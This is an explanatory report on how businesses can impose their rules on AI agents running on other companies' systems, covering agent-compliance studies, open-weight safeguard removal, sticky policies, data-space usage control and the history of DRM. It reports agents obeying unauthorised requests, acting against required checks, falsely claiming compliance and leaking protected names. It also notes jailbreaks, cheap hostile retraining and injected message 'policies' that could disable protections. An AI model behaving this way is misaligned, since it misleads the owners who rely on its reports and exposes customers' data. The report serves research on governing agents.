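In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) measured how much difference written rules make. They wrote 60 risky office tasks and 60 safe ones, ran five models on all of them, and reviewed every run by hand. In one risky task, a user asks the agent to share a folder of welcome documents with a new engineer, but one of the three files contains pay information that only managers and the personnel department may see. With a prompt that asked for speed and discouraged unnecessary questions, the models broke company policy in 286 of 300 risky runs (95.3%). Adding the company's general rules to the prompt reduced this to 122 runs (40.7%).

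| Model | Violations in 60 risky tasks, no written rules | Violations with rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini | 59 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 59 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 | 19 |

The researchers deliberately withheld facts such as which file was confidential and which contact had left the company, so even a very obedient model would have made some mistakes. The drop in violations was still large, but its size depended heavily on the model. The same rules removed almost three quarters of Claude Sonnet 4.6's violations but few of GPT-5.4 nano's. If a host chooses the model, owners can't assume that a prompt that worked on their own system will work on the host's.

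An agent may also retrieve a rule without following it. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) tested six models as support agents after a service outage. Company policy was to create a ticket, offer the customer a 30-day extension, then offer a 50% credit if the customer declined, and pay a refund only if the customer declined that too. The researchers compared giving an agent every tool from the start, having a coordinator pass work to specialist agents, and using the design of their own company, Skilder, in which an agent unlocks tools by taking on a role.

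In the first trial, the agents retrieved the policy in 89 of 90 runs but completed the task correctly in only 53. They often told the customer about the extension without using the tool to record the offer. In the second trial, the customer declined the extension and asked for a refund. The agents retrieved the policy in all 90 runs and succeeded in 48. In the third, where a refund could eventually become valid, they paid it too early in 32 of 90 runs. Stettler and colleagues then added a check outside the model that blocked refunds until the earlier steps had taken place, and no early refund went through in 60 further runs. They have a product to sell, but by their own figures the plain arrangement did at least as well as theirs in the first two trials.

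These agents found the policy far more often than the ones Truong and colleagues tested, probably because they had a dedicated tool for fetching it and only one policy to fetch. An owner can apparently improve retrieval a lot by making the rules easy to find, but getting the agent to apply them correctly seems harder.

Longer sets of rules are even harder to follow. In *HANDBOOK.md*, Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) gave agents 65 office tasks, each with a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The best of 30 configurations, which used Claude Fable 5, met every requirement in 36.2% of runs. Each task had about 13 requirements, so even an agent that met about 92% of them would get that score if its mistakes were independent. The requirements it missed could still include a serious one, such as the ban on sharing a customer's address.

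Some of the failures that Panavas and colleagues describe would matter especially when an agent works on another company's system. Agents obeyed plausible requests from people who had no authority to make them. Some ran a required check and then acted against its result. Others reported that they had complied when they hadn't, which is a serious problem if the owner has only the agent's account of what it did.

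A few trial runs may show an owner which rules a particular agent ignores, because many failures appear not to be random. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared instruction files with 6,541 changes that agents made to the code of 268 real projects. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the instructions split sharply into those they followed consistently and those they essentially never followed. Wording also matters. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers inserted one policy, written in four styles, into the instruction files of 86 tasks. The style changed how often agents complied, whereas earlier experiments had found no effect from the length of the file or the position of the rule in it.

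### Training the rule into the model

Training changes the model itself, so the resulting behaviour goes wherever the model goes, without depending on a file reaching the model or on space in its prompt. It may also extend to situations that nobody thought to write a rule for. This makes training the main candidate for carrying the maker's rule against misleading sellers, since software can't check most of what that rule forbids.

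Training is much less suitable for the maker's other rules. A developer can train a model to be honest with everyone it deals with, but is unlikely to train one to spend at most 500 euros an order on behalf of one furniture firm. The maker will usually accept the tendencies the developer chose and add its own rules in writing.

There is little direct evidence on how far such tendencies can replace written rules. The closest is one of Stettler and colleagues' trials, in which a security manager asks the agent to check a customer for fraud, write to the customer, and export all the customer's personal data. The request sounds professional, but writing to the customer would alert a fraud suspect, and the manager has no permission for the export. The agent had no rule about either. With every tool available, the agents handled the request properly in 12 of 60 runs. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in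 all 10 of its runs, while the other five models succeeded in only 2 of their combined 50. Some models may therefore be able to supply a sensible rule for themselves, though ten runs of one scenario are limited evidence.

In Wu and Gong's tests, models without written rules avoided a violation in only 14 of 300 risky runs. These results are weaker evidence against this idea than they appear, because the researchers had hidden the facts that made the actions wrong, and a conscientious new employee without those facts might also have shared the folder.

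### Who can retrain the model

Whether a trained rule survives on a host's system depends largely on who holds the weights. If the developer serves the model from its own computers, a host can send the model text but can't alter it. A host that runs the harness could still replace the maker's written rules, and the maker would then depend on the model to refuse the worst of the new ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that providers of closed models, whose weights are not public, can also monitor and control use more closely. But according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), even heavily protected closed models remain susceptible to jailbreaks, inputs that lead a model to ignore its safeguards.

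Anyone can download, run and alter a model with open weights, so the host can change the model as well as its instructions. Further training can remove limits that earlier training put in. A licence may forbid this, but it doesn't make it impossible. The *International AI Safety Report* says safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, but adds that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove them.

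The incentive to interfere would depend on the host. A cloud company that rents space to the maker has little reason to interfere with the maker's agent. A marketplace that requires buyers' agents to run on its own machines might have more reason, since it could profit from agents that accept higher prices. If the maker's agent used an open model, the marketplace could retrain its copy, and the maker might notice only that it was paying more for timber.

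Researchers have been trying to make trained limits harder to remove, mostly to keep open models from helping people cause serious harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two findings from 2025. One group found that filtering text about biological hazards out of a model's training data made the model more than ten times as resistant to learning the material in later training as adding safeguards after the initial training did. The other finding was that the best available methods for making a model forget something it had learned withstood only several hundred steps of hostile retraining, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights.

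Measuring resistance in training steps can also make it sound stronger than it is. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that even when a model withstands thousands of steps, hostile retraining may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. It also finds that the technical reports for most leading open models include no tests of whether their safeguards survive such changes. It identifies only one model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported retraining it adversarially before release.

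There was no general solution by late 2026. In February 2026, *Beyond the Binary* called built-in safeguards for open models promising but "early-stage and technically demanding". In November, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* still said that available safeguards typically fail across the range of changes a later user could make, and listed resistance to tampering among the central unsolved technical problems.

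Filtering, the most successful of these methods, may not help much with honesty. It works by keeping the model ignorant, and a purchasing agent can do its job without knowing anything about pathogens. But to haggle over oak boards, the agent has to understand what the seller believes and what might change the seller's mind, which is most of what it would need to mislead the seller. A developer who wants an honest negotiator has to train how the model uses this knowledge, and a host with the weights may be able to retrain the model to use it differently.

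### Relying on a model's values

The case for relying on a model's values is like the case for hiring an honest buyer. An employer can't list every misleading thing a buyer might say to a timber merchant, so it looks for someone who understands what misleading people means and doesn't want to do it. If a model reliably had that disposition, it would behave well on hosts with no enforcement point, in situations the owner hadn't foreseen, and after the harness had dropped half its instructions. No other method available to the maker would do as much to uphold its fourth rule.

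But an agent with good values could still lack facts it needs. Wang and colleagues argue that some decisions depend on information about the user that isn't in the prompt, and that no model, however capable, can make up for its absence. An honest agent might still book a haulier that the maker had promised a customer never to use again, if the prompt didn't mention the promise.

The more serious objection is that a host can't verify an agent's values. When the maker's agent cites another yard's lower price, the timber merchant sees only the message and doesn't know which model wrote it, whether anyone has retrained that model, or what instructions the model received. The maker can say that its agent is honest, but a maker who wanted to bluff would say the same. Protected hardware can sometimes prove that a particular model was running, but this doesn't show how the model would behave in this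 negotiation.

Testing the model would help somewhat, but only for situations like those in the tests. Stettler and colleagues point out that although Claude Opus 4.7 had a perfect score in the fraud trial, the tools for contacting the customer and exporting the data were available throughout, and nothing outside the model would have stopped it from using them.

The maker can judge the agent better than the merchant can, because it chose the model, wrote the instructions and can read the agent's messages over many months. It may come to trust the agent for good reasons but have no way to pass them on. A merchant dealing with the agent for the first time would do better to ask for a copy of the other yard's quote.

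## Sticky policies: rules attached by encryption

An owner can put rules into an agent and also attach them to the data the agent hands over. Researchers call a machine-readable policy that travels with data a sticky policy. The furniture maker might want one for a customer's address, because once the delivery firm has the address, the firm can copy it, and the agent's instructions and training don't affect what the firm does with it.

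In *Platform for Enterprise Privacy Practices* (2002), Karjoth, Schunter and Waidner described a system in which customers' privacy preferences would travel with their personal data so that companies could always enforce them. But if a preference is merely stored next to a name and address, any recipient can delete it. Pearson and Casassa Mont note in their 2011 article *Sticky Policies* that the 2002 proposal had no strong way of holding policies and data together. With Bramhall, their colleague at HP Labs, they had proposed using encryption for this in *Towards Accountable Management of Privacy and Identity Information* (2003), so that a recipient would have to deal with the policy before it could read the data. They described the resulting enforcement as "strong but not impregnable".

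### The protocol, message by message

The protocol in the 2011 article depends on a trust authority, a third party that withholds the data's decryption key until the recipient has accepted the policy. A consumer organisation or a certification authority could do this job, and the sender can name several in case one is unavailable. Each party has a public key, which others use to encrypt messages to it, and a private key, which it uses to decrypt those messages and sign its own.

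Suppose the maker's agent books transport for a wardrobe and has to give the delivery firm the customer's address. The exchange would go like this:

1. The maker's software writes the policy, which limits the address to this delivery and requires deletion after 30 days. It also generates a secret key, K, and encrypts the address with it.
2. It sends the firm the policy, the encrypted address, and a sealed packet that only the trust authority can open. The packet contains K and a hash of the policy, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text. The maker signs the packet.
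3. The firm forwards the policy and the sealed packet to the authority.
4. The authority checks the policy and the firm, and may require a signed statement that the firm will comply. It logs the promise.
5. If everything is in order, the authority sends K and the hash to the firm, encrypted so that only the firm can read them. The firm decrypts the address.

In Pearson and Casassa Mont's notation, the sealed packet S in step 2 is

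S = Enc(PubTA, K ∥ h(Policy))

and the whole message is

Policy, S, Sig(PrivUser, S), Enc(K, PII)

Enc(k, x) means x encrypted with the key k, Sig is a signature, h is the hash function, and ∥ joins two items together. PubTA is the authority's public key, PrivUser is the sender's private key, and PII stands for personally identifiable information, in this case the address. The reply in step 5 is

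Enc(PubSP, K ∥ h(Policy))

where PubSP is the public key of the service provider, here the delivery firm.

The hash protects the policy's wording. If the firm changed "30 days" to "300 days" in its readable copy, the authority would find that the text no longer matched the hash in the packet. The firm also couldn't seal a new packet around a weaker policy, because it doesn't yet have K. The maker's signature shows who made the packet, but Pearson and Casassa Mont point out that it proves only that the sender set up the binding at some past time. The customer may have withdrawn consent since.

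Step 4 produces evidence of what the firm agreed to. The authority's log, which a third party keeps, ties the firm's promise to one exact text. The authority can also look the firm up on a blacklist or in a reputation system, or ask for attestation, a signed report from the firm's hardware stating which software it is running. The promise shows only that the firm was willing to make it, but these checks may indicate how the firm is likely to behave.

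Step 5 lets the firm verify that the policy it received is the one the maker sealed. It also leaves the authority holding K, so the authority could read the encrypted address if it obtained a copy. To reduce this risk, Pearson and Casassa Mont suggest dividing the key among several authorities so that the firm needs shares from, say, two out of three. No single authority could then open the data, and the firm could still get the key if one of them was offline.

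The maker's choice of rules would be limited, though. In one arrangement they describe, each recipient publishes a "Manifesto" of the policies its systems support, and senders choose from that list and fill in details such as the deletion period. A delivery firm whose systems didn't support deletion would leave that policy off its list.

In another variant, which goes back to the 2003 paper, the sender uses identifier-based encryption to make the text of the policy the public key. The authority generates the matching decryption key only when a recipient has met the conditions. If a firm edited the text, the key it requested wouldn't decrypt the data. *The HP Time Vault Service* describes a simple prototype in which the text is a date and time, and a server publishes each decryption key when that time arrives. This can keep a document closed until March 1, but it can't close the document again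 on March 31, and the maker wants something closer to that for the address.

### What the maker controls afterwards

Until the authority releases K, the maker controls access to the address, because the delivery firm can't read the encrypted copy stored on its own computer. First access is therefore "controllable", the term Pretschner and colleagues used for rules a provider can ensure.

Pearson and Casassa Mont write that "after the personal data have been decrypted, the binding is broken". The recipient can then use the data in ways the policy forbids. A clerk at the delivery firm could paste the address into a marketing list. The protocol requires no message on the thirtieth day, so neither the maker nor the authority would learn whether the firm had deleted the address. If the address leaked, the log would show what the firm had promised, but not whether the firm was the source.

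Passing the data on has the same weakness. A delivery firm that hires a subcontractor is supposed to repeat the whole process, and it may add constraints to the policy but not remove any. The encryption can't enforce this, because the firm has already decrypted the address and can email it to the driver.

Pearson and Casassa Mont listed recipients who break their promises among the problems they were still working on. They considered combining sticky policies with an operating system that protects data after decryption, but found that the available options either scaled poorly or had unrealistic requirements for the recipient's hardware or operating system. Watermarks don't enforce a policy either. Sellers of films and games had the same problem once a customer's machine had decrypted a copy.

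The protocol is therefore most useful with a recipient that means to behave well but might be careless, or one that has something to lose if a record of its promise comes out. That may well describe the maker's usual delivery firm, but perhaps not a haulier its agent has just found on the web.

### EnCoRe and the search for users

HP's researchers developed the idea further in EnCoRe (Ensuring Consent and Revocation), a British project with academic and industrial partners. According to the University of Oxford's *Ensuring Consent and Revocation* page, the project was meant to let people change their minds after consenting to the use of their data. People usually give this consent once, in vague terms, and have no reliable way to withdraw it.

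EnCoRe's software kept a registry of where each person's data had gone and which sticky policies had gone with it. When someone edited their preferences, the system looked up the recipients and sent them the changes in batches. A recipient that also ran EnCoRe's software would translate the new preferences into rules for its own databases. If a recipient didn't run it, the sender couldn't rely on the rules being kept, so the sender's software assessed how much data to release, and could leave out details or send only statistics. Withholding data would be hard in the maker's delivery, because a driver needs the whole address.

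By 2011 the project had built the core mechanisms, including a version of the protocol above, and planned to deploy them with a customer. Almost two years later, an information sheet from EnCoRe (2013) invited patients to focus groups about consent in biobanks, which store tissue and blood samples for research. This suggests that researchers on the biobank study were still finding out what patients wanted.

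Commercial interest had been thin even before EnCoRe. In the panel slides *Business Impact of Research on Policy for Distributed Systems and Networks*, Casassa Mont (2007) listed sticky policies among HP Labs' successful technology transfers but called privacy-aware policy management a niche. Casassa Mont added that businesses gave priority to other kinds of compliance, such as with the Sarbanes-Oxley rules on company accounts, and warned that academic success doesn't imply business success. *Identity = Data + Policies*, a blog post from July 2007, says that little had changed in commercial identity management since HP Labs proposed attaching policies to data a few years earlier.

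Later reviews are not much more encouraging. *SoK* (2019), a review of research on privacy policies, finds that most work on machine-readable privacy languages had little or no impact, which it attributes partly to policies that ordinary people couldn't understand. It makes an exception for P3P, a web standard that let sites publish their privacy practices in a form browsers could read. *Sticky Policies* (Rizzardi, Sicari and Coen-Porisini, 2020), a survey with the same main title as the 2011 article, still treats sticky policies as a research subject with limitations and open issues. It looks mainly at connected devices, cloud computing and networks that fetch content by name.

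How policies should apply to derived data is an open problem, and it matters more for agents than it did for files. *Towards a computer-interpretable actionable formal model to encode data governance rules* (2019) observes that schemes of this kind aim to state a policy for one specific piece of data and pay very little attention to data derived from it. If the delivery firm combines the customer's address with twenty others to plan a route, it isn't clear which policy, if any, applies to the route.

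### Usage control in data spaces

Companies already use a less ambitious version of the idea in European data spaces, where organisations share data directly with each other under common rules. Each participant runs a program called a connector. Two connectors negotiate a policy, which becomes part of an agreement, and the provider's connector checks the agreement before it transfers any data. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports that the Eclipse Dataspace Components (EDC), a widely used set of connector software, is the reference implementation in Catena-X, the car industry's data space, and in a growing number of others.

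Participants write their policies in the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL). An ODRL policy lists permissions, prohibitions and duties, each connecting a party, an action and an asset. The maker could use it to permit the delivery firm to read an address for delivery, with a duty to delete it after 30 days. *Extracting ODRL Policies from Business Process Models* (2026) reports that the International Data Spaces Association requires ODRL for all usage-control policies in its Dataspace Protocol, and that Gaia-X, a European data infrastructure initiative, has adopted ODRL's model for its policies. ODRL is also in the process of becoming an ISO standard.

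Agreeing on a language hasn't settled what every policy written in it means. A provider needs to know whether a consumer's request conflicts with its policy before any data moves. *Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL* (2025) argues that this check requires a precise formal definition, because applications have evaluated ODRL policies in different ways. Joshi and colleagues add that ODRL defines duties but doesn't specify how to enforce them or track them from creation to fulfilment.

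EDC enforces little of what an agreement may contain. Lee and Lee explain that it checks credentials, authorises transfers, and can stop a transfer under way, but no part of it alters the data to carry out a duty. Once the data has left, duties such as deletion after 30 days are only declarations. In their view, participants honour these duties because they are organisations that have signed a contract and can be sued. They note that other software in the International Data Spaces tradition does enforce duties automatically in production.

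Like HP's protocol, this arrangement checks first access and keeps a record of the promise, since both parties hold a copy of the agreement, but it has no independent authority holding the keys. Later use is about as hard to control as it was in 2011.

Lee and Lee, who work at the Korea Trade Network, used a trial installation of EDC to test how well a duty is preserved as it passes from one party to another. A standard duty remained unchanged through a full negotiation and appeared intact in the agreement on both sides. The duty they wanted, hiding certain fields before an AI model could read them, wasn't in the standard vocabulary, and the software would not register it. They got it accepted by adding a new term, which took 18 lines of changes to existing files and two new files.

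EDC records the cancellation of an agreement in a separate register, so a checker that read only the agreement kept approving requests, 439 in total, for the full 30 seconds of the test. A checker that also read the register refused the first request after 34 milliseconds. Checking every action added about 20 milliseconds to each step, or roughly a second over a 50-step task. Reusing each decision for five seconds removed nearly all of that delay but let through 99 requests after cancellation.

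### Policies on agents' messages

Several recent proposals apply the same idea to agents. *Policy-Bound Governance for Privacy-Preserving Multi-Agent AI Systems Across Multiple Service Providers* (M M, 2026) proposes attaching a fixed policy to every prompt, memory entry and output, listing the regions, companies and purposes for which agents may use it. Each agent would check the policy itself before acting, and anything made from the data would inherit it. The abstract reports no test. *The Data Artifact Management (DAM) Protocol for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, specifies a similar "governance envelope" that states where an item came from, who may access it and how long they may keep it. Under both proposals, the rules would be enforced on another company's system only if that company ran software that follows them.

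Other designs put the policy in the message. In *LLM-X* (2026), a system for negotiations between people's personal agents, every message carries a record of the consent it relies on, and a gateway checks the message's format before delivering it. *JustAct* (2025) goes further by letting agents extract policies from one another's messages and reason about which actions those policies permit. *Anumati* (2026) formalises something like the recipient's promise with the roles reversed. The agent that receives a call publishes its terms with a version number and a hash, and the calling agent can work out exactly what has changed since it last agreed.

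The A2A protocol, a common standard for messages between agents, has room for a policy in each message's metadata. But AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that under A2A's guide, developers should treat such additions from an outside party as untrusted input and must not use them to bypass an agent's main security controls. This is sensible, since a hostile sender could otherwise write a "policy" that switched off the recipient's protections. As a result, the maker's policy reaches the delivery firm's agent as an untrusted request, and the firm's own software has to decide whether to adopt it.

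Joshi and colleagues' prototype is meant to check messages between agents as well as the tools an agent uses. However, it only simulates credential verification, and its connection to A2A is unfinished.

Lee and Lee did test models, using certificates of origin, which are trade documents that list public facts such as the country of origin alongside the names of the exporter and the buyer. The agreement included a duty to anonymise the names. In one condition, they stated the duty in the model's prompt. In another, software turned the duty into a filter at a gateway, which removed the names before the document reached the model.

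Across nine model configurations, the names reached the model in all 439 trials that relied on the prompt, and in none of the 439 that used the filter. The models completed 219 of 220 ordinary tasks either way. With the prompt alone, they repeated a protected name in 61 answers, 52 of which came from one small open model. Three configurations never repeated a name in tasks designed to extract the names, but the names were still in their context. In a separate set of 895 adversarial trials using prompts alone, 52 answers gave away a protected name, and in 27 of those the model quoted the name while refusing to reveal it.

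The filter depended on the names being in labelled fields. In a separate run without models, it removed every name in 105 ordinary cases. When the name was in a free-text remark, an attached scan or similar material, it got through in all seven cases that the researchers could check automatically. They don't know how much of a typical trade document consists of such material.

The filter runs on the data provider's side, so it protects the names by withholding them from the visiting agent, and it doesn't travel with them to the other company's computers. The maker could use such a gateway to keep phone numbers or order histories from the delivery firm's agent, but not the address, which the firm needs. The gateway can also attach an expiry date to files it produces, and agents could not open the file in any of the seven cases where it had expired. An expiry date would help if the firm's agent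 fetched the address from the maker each time, but not if the agent saved a copy.

### When the recipient is an agent

An agent that receives data with a sticky policy will probably use it to make something else, such as a summary, a booking or an instruction to another agent, and each of these may contain the protected information without its label. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, argues that data rules for agents therefore have to govern what an agent may produce from which data, and it has proposed a policy language for this purpose. A filter on the final output can catch a street address, but it can't establish whether the agent derived a total or a summary in a permitted way. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy research, concludes that there is still no way to state a privacy policy for an agent's whole workflow and guarantee its enforcement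 from end to end.

Delegation makes the label easier to lose. Lee and Lee designed, but did not test, a way for a data owner to limit what a recipient's agents may pass to their helpers. The design restricts only what a helper can request from the provider, so an agent with permission to read the quantity of goods in a shipment can still paste that figure into the prompt of a helper that has no such permission. The agreement also binds an organisation, but the program handling the data may be three delegations away and run by a company the provider has never heard of.

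Encryption also does less to enforce the maker's other two rules. It can protect an address because the delivery firm can't use the address until it gets the key. The maker has nothing comparable that it could withhold to enforce a ban on misleading sellers, and little to enforce a spending limit unless it can withhold the means of payment. The maker could encrypt the agent together with its rules and make a host promise to respect them before receiving the key. But an ordinary computer has to decrypt the agent to run it, and the host could then remove the rules. This would give the host a working agent that could keep placing orders in the maker's name, as well as a readable copy of its data.

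## The record of digital rights management

Digital rights management (DRM) is the largest test so far of enforcing a sender's rules on a recipient's machine. Film studios, record labels and games publishers have used it since the 1990s to have customers' own machines enforce rules about the copies they buy, such as a ban on passing them on or a limit of three devices. Copyright protection was also one of the intended uses of UCON. A customer who buys a film gets it in encrypted form, but the player must be able to decrypt it so that the customer can watch it. The customer therefore has both the encrypted film and the means to decrypt it, and the seller relies on the player to decrypt it only as the licence allows.

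*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers, lists what a DRM system has to ensure. The customer must not be able to remove the encryption and send the file to someone else, run a clone of the system on another machine, disobey the licence, or separate the rules from the content. An owner who sends an agent to run on a host's computer would want much the same guarantees.

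### Six systems

| System | What it protects | In use from | Notable public breaks | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSS | DVDs | 1996 | 1999 | Lawsuits |
| HDCP | The link between a player and a screen | 2000 | Weakness published in 2001, full break in 2010 | Legal threats, a redesigned version |
| Sony BMG's CD software | Music CDs | 2005 | Exposed in October 2005 | Recall and settlements |
| AACS | HD DVD and Blu-ray discs | 2006 | December 2006 | New keys on later discs |
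| Widevine and PlayReady | Streamed video | By 2010 | Software-only versions, in 2019 and 2024 | Best picture quality only on devices with protected hardware |
| Denuvo | PC games | 2014 | Game by game, then a general bypass in late 2025 | Regular online checks, a lawsuit |

The DVD encryption scheme CSS was broken after about three years. The studios could then no longer prevent copying of any DVD, old or new, because stronger encryption would have made their customers' players useless. Even so, according to Biddle and colleagues, CSS-protected DVDs "succeeded beyond the wildest expectations of the industry".

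The designers of AACS tried to make the next break repairable. If someone extracted a player's keys, the studios could leave those keys off later discs, and the player's maker would have to issue an update. The first break came within a year of the launch, and the studios changed the keys. Another break followed in May 2007, about a week before the first discs with the new keys went on sale. New keys could protect only future discs, and customers with an affected player had to update it to watch new films. The HDCP break of 2010 probably did the studios little harm, since people could already copy the discs.

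Sony BMG's software mostly harmed the company's own customers. It installed itself on their Windows computers when they played a CD, and hid there. A security researcher exposed it on October 31, 2005, and criminals soon used it to hide malicious programs. Sony BMG recalled the discs in November, after selling about two million, and later settled with customers and regulators. The case gives a delivery firm good reason to be wary if it is asked to install a stranger's enforcement software.

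Streaming services have an advantage over disc makers because each viewing requires contact with the service, which can refuse an old player or close an account. Copies of popular series still appear online soon after release. In December 2025, Spotify said a third party had bypassed the DRM on some of its audio files. The company disabled the accounts involved but could not recover the files already taken.

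Denuvo makes a game hard to alter so that pirates can't easily remove its copy protection. Craig's *Denuvo reportedly adds mandatory 14-day online checks* reports that hackers announced a general bypass in late 2025, and that pirated copies then appeared much sooner, sometimes on release day. Denuvo and the publisher 2K reportedly responded by making some games require an internet connection every 14 days. Notebookcheck expected this to trouble paying customers more than pirates, and cited a report that every Denuvo game had already been broken. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reports that some players won't use the bypass because it gives a hacker's software deep access to their computers.

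Pirates are also removing Denuvo from individual games faster than before. InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026) reports that six games were cracked in a single day in September 2026. Most of the recently cracked games were old, but Capcom's new game *Pragmata* had resisted cracking for only about a month. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), a cracked copy of a new *Assassin's Creed* game was circulating before its official release on July 9.

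### One copy is enough

Biddle and colleagues used "darknet" for all the ways people share copies, from file-sharing networks to discs passed between friends. (The word now usually means hidden parts of the internet.) They assumed that some users will be able to copy any widely distributed work, that users will copy works if they can and want to, and that fast connections link users to each other. Under these assumptions, a DRM system can fail completely even if most customers can't break it, because once one person has made an unprotected copy, everyone else can get that copy.

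The size of the audience makes a leak very likely. Suppose a million people buy a film, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being able and willing to make a copy. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does is

(1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.00005

or about 1 in 22,000. Freedom to Tinker's *DarkNet* (2002), a blog post on the paper, concludes that where file sharing is widespread, copy prevention has to be perfect. It calls this "break once, infringe anywhere".

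Biddle and colleagues call a system weak if an attacker can use what they learn from breaking one player to break all the others, and strong if they can't. CSS was weak in this sense. But even a strong system leaks once an attacker breaks one player, because the attacker can then release everything that player is entitled to open.

"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" argues that the effectiveness of DRM depends on how copies spread. If copies reached everyone instantly, even sophisticated DRM would be ineffective. If people shared only within small, isolated groups, even a weak system would be highly effective, because each group would have to break the protection itself. Real networks lie in between, and the paper calls for measurements of how quickly copies spread. Much of the paper concerns legal action, which had already shut down Napster and the early music servers because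 each had a central point that a court could reach.

The commercial argument against DRM is that it makes a purchased song less useful than a free pirated copy. Sellers would therefore probably earn more from unprotected songs, which are as useful as pirated ones, and should compete with piracy on convenience and price.

### The value of delay

Publishers can reply that copy protection may pay for itself even if it is eventually broken, because a new game earns much of its money in its first weeks.

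In *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, William Volckmann of the University of North Carolina studied 86 games released with Denuvo on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. According to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, most publishers keep sales figures private, so Volckmann estimated relative changes in sales from the number of new Steam reviews and, for single-player games, the average number of active players.

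Volckmann compared games whose copy protection pirates broke early with games whose protection lasted longer. This comparison would mislead if pirates targeted the most successful games first, but price, user ratings and other traits didn't predict which games' protection would be broken quickly, according to heise's *Games*. TechSpot reports that he therefore used the apparently random timing of the breaks to estimate their effect.

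Once a pirated version was available, revenue was about 19% lower on average in each later week. The total loss therefore depended on how much of the game's revenue was still to come. If d is the weekly loss and S(t) is the share of total revenue that a game would normally earn after week t, the total loss is roughly

L(t) ≈ d × S(t)

When a game's protection is broken in the first week, S is close to 1, and Volckmann found a loss of about 20%. When the break came after six weeks, the loss was 5%, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*. By this formula, about a quarter of the revenue was still to come. After 12 weeks, almost no revenue was still to come, and a break made practically no difference.

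Press reports differ on what the study's average figures measure. HotHardware's *Study Claims Quick Denuvo DRM Cracks Will Cost Game Publishers Big Money* quotes the study as finding that Denuvo protected a mean of 15% and a median of 20% of total revenue, while heise presents the same figures as the drop in revenue during the first 12 weeks. In either case the benefit comes early, and Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* quotes Volckmann as seeing "little justification to employ Denuvo long-term".

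The study estimates sales from reviews and player counts, which are only a rough guide. Every game in the sample had Denuvo at launch, so the study also can't measure how many people chose not to buy a game because of it.

Some publishers already use Denuvo only around a game's launch. TechSpot's *007 First Light drops Denuvo from Steam version* (2026) reports that IO Interactive removed it from the game after two months. The game had sold three million copies in its first two weeks. But all the games Volckmann studied came out before the 2025 bypass. The retailer Galaxus points out in its magazine that the argument for delaying piracy fails if pirates have the game before launch day. If that becomes normal, Denuvo's benefit could fall close to zero, even though Volckmann's estimates were right for those earlier games.

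### What happened when music labels dropped DRM

The music industry provides better evidence on what DRM costs the seller. In April 2007, EMI announced that it would remove DRM from its whole catalogue. The other three major labels did not finish removing it from theirs until April 2009. In *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, Laurina Zhang (2014) used those two years as a natural experiment, comparing sales of EMI's albums with sales of the other labels' albums before and after EMI's change. The sample covered monthly US sales of 5,864 albums by 634 artists, all released before 2007.

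In simplified form, the equation is

log(salesᵢₜ + 1) = β(EMIᵢ × Afterₜ) + δᵢ + µₜ + controls + εᵢₜ

Here i is an album and t is a month. EMIᵢ is 1 for EMI's albums and 0 for the rest, and Afterₜ is 1 from April 2007. The term δᵢ accounts for anything constant about an album, such as its genre, µₜ accounts for anything that affected all albums that month, and εᵢₜ is the remaining variation. β measures how much more EMI's digital sales changed than the other labels' did. Zhang converts β to a proportional change by calculating e^β − 1, so a β of about 0.095 gives 10%.

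Digital sales rose by about 10% after EMI dropped DRM, and estimates with different controls ranged from 8% to 13%. EMI's former head of digital operations gave a similar figure for the company's own sales. Sales rose by about 30% for albums that had sold poorly but did not rise for the best sellers.

Zhang attributes this to discovery. Most people have already heard the hits, but a fan who can easily share an obscure album may win it new listeners. Artists who had albums with both EMI and another label allowed a test of this. After EMI's change, their less popular albums on other labels also sold more, though those files had not changed. The greater usefulness of unprotected files can't easily explain this increase, which fits the idea that people heard one album and then bought another.

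EMI didn't choose the date at random, so something else might have lifted its sales. But the decision surprised the industry, and Zhang found no clear upward trend in EMI's relative sales beforehand. The other labels began selling part of their catalogues without DRM on Amazon in late 2007, so some of the comparison albums had lost their DRM too, which probably makes the estimate too low.

Both studies support the premise that copies leak, but they suggest different policies for the seller. One likely reason is that a game makes most of its sales in a few weeks, while Zhang's albums had been on sale for months or decades. Another reason is that the labels were selling the same music on CDs, mostly without protection. Pirates could copy the CD, so locking the download did little to stop them, but it did inconvenience people who had paid.

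### Why some systems lasted

Closed hardware has probably helped digital rights management most. A PC owner can inspect and alter almost any program on the machine, but console makers design their chips to run only software they have approved. Microsoft's Xbox One, released in 2013, went more than ten years without a public hack that let people play pirated games.

Renewable keys limit how long a break is useful if the seller can change them faster than people can share them. Biddle and colleagues note that satellite and cable companies changed some keys every few seconds. They add that a company's exposure to piracy is proportional to the number of customers who share a key. A satellite broadcaster with one key for millions of homes was therefore more exposed than a cable company that could send different signals to smaller groups.

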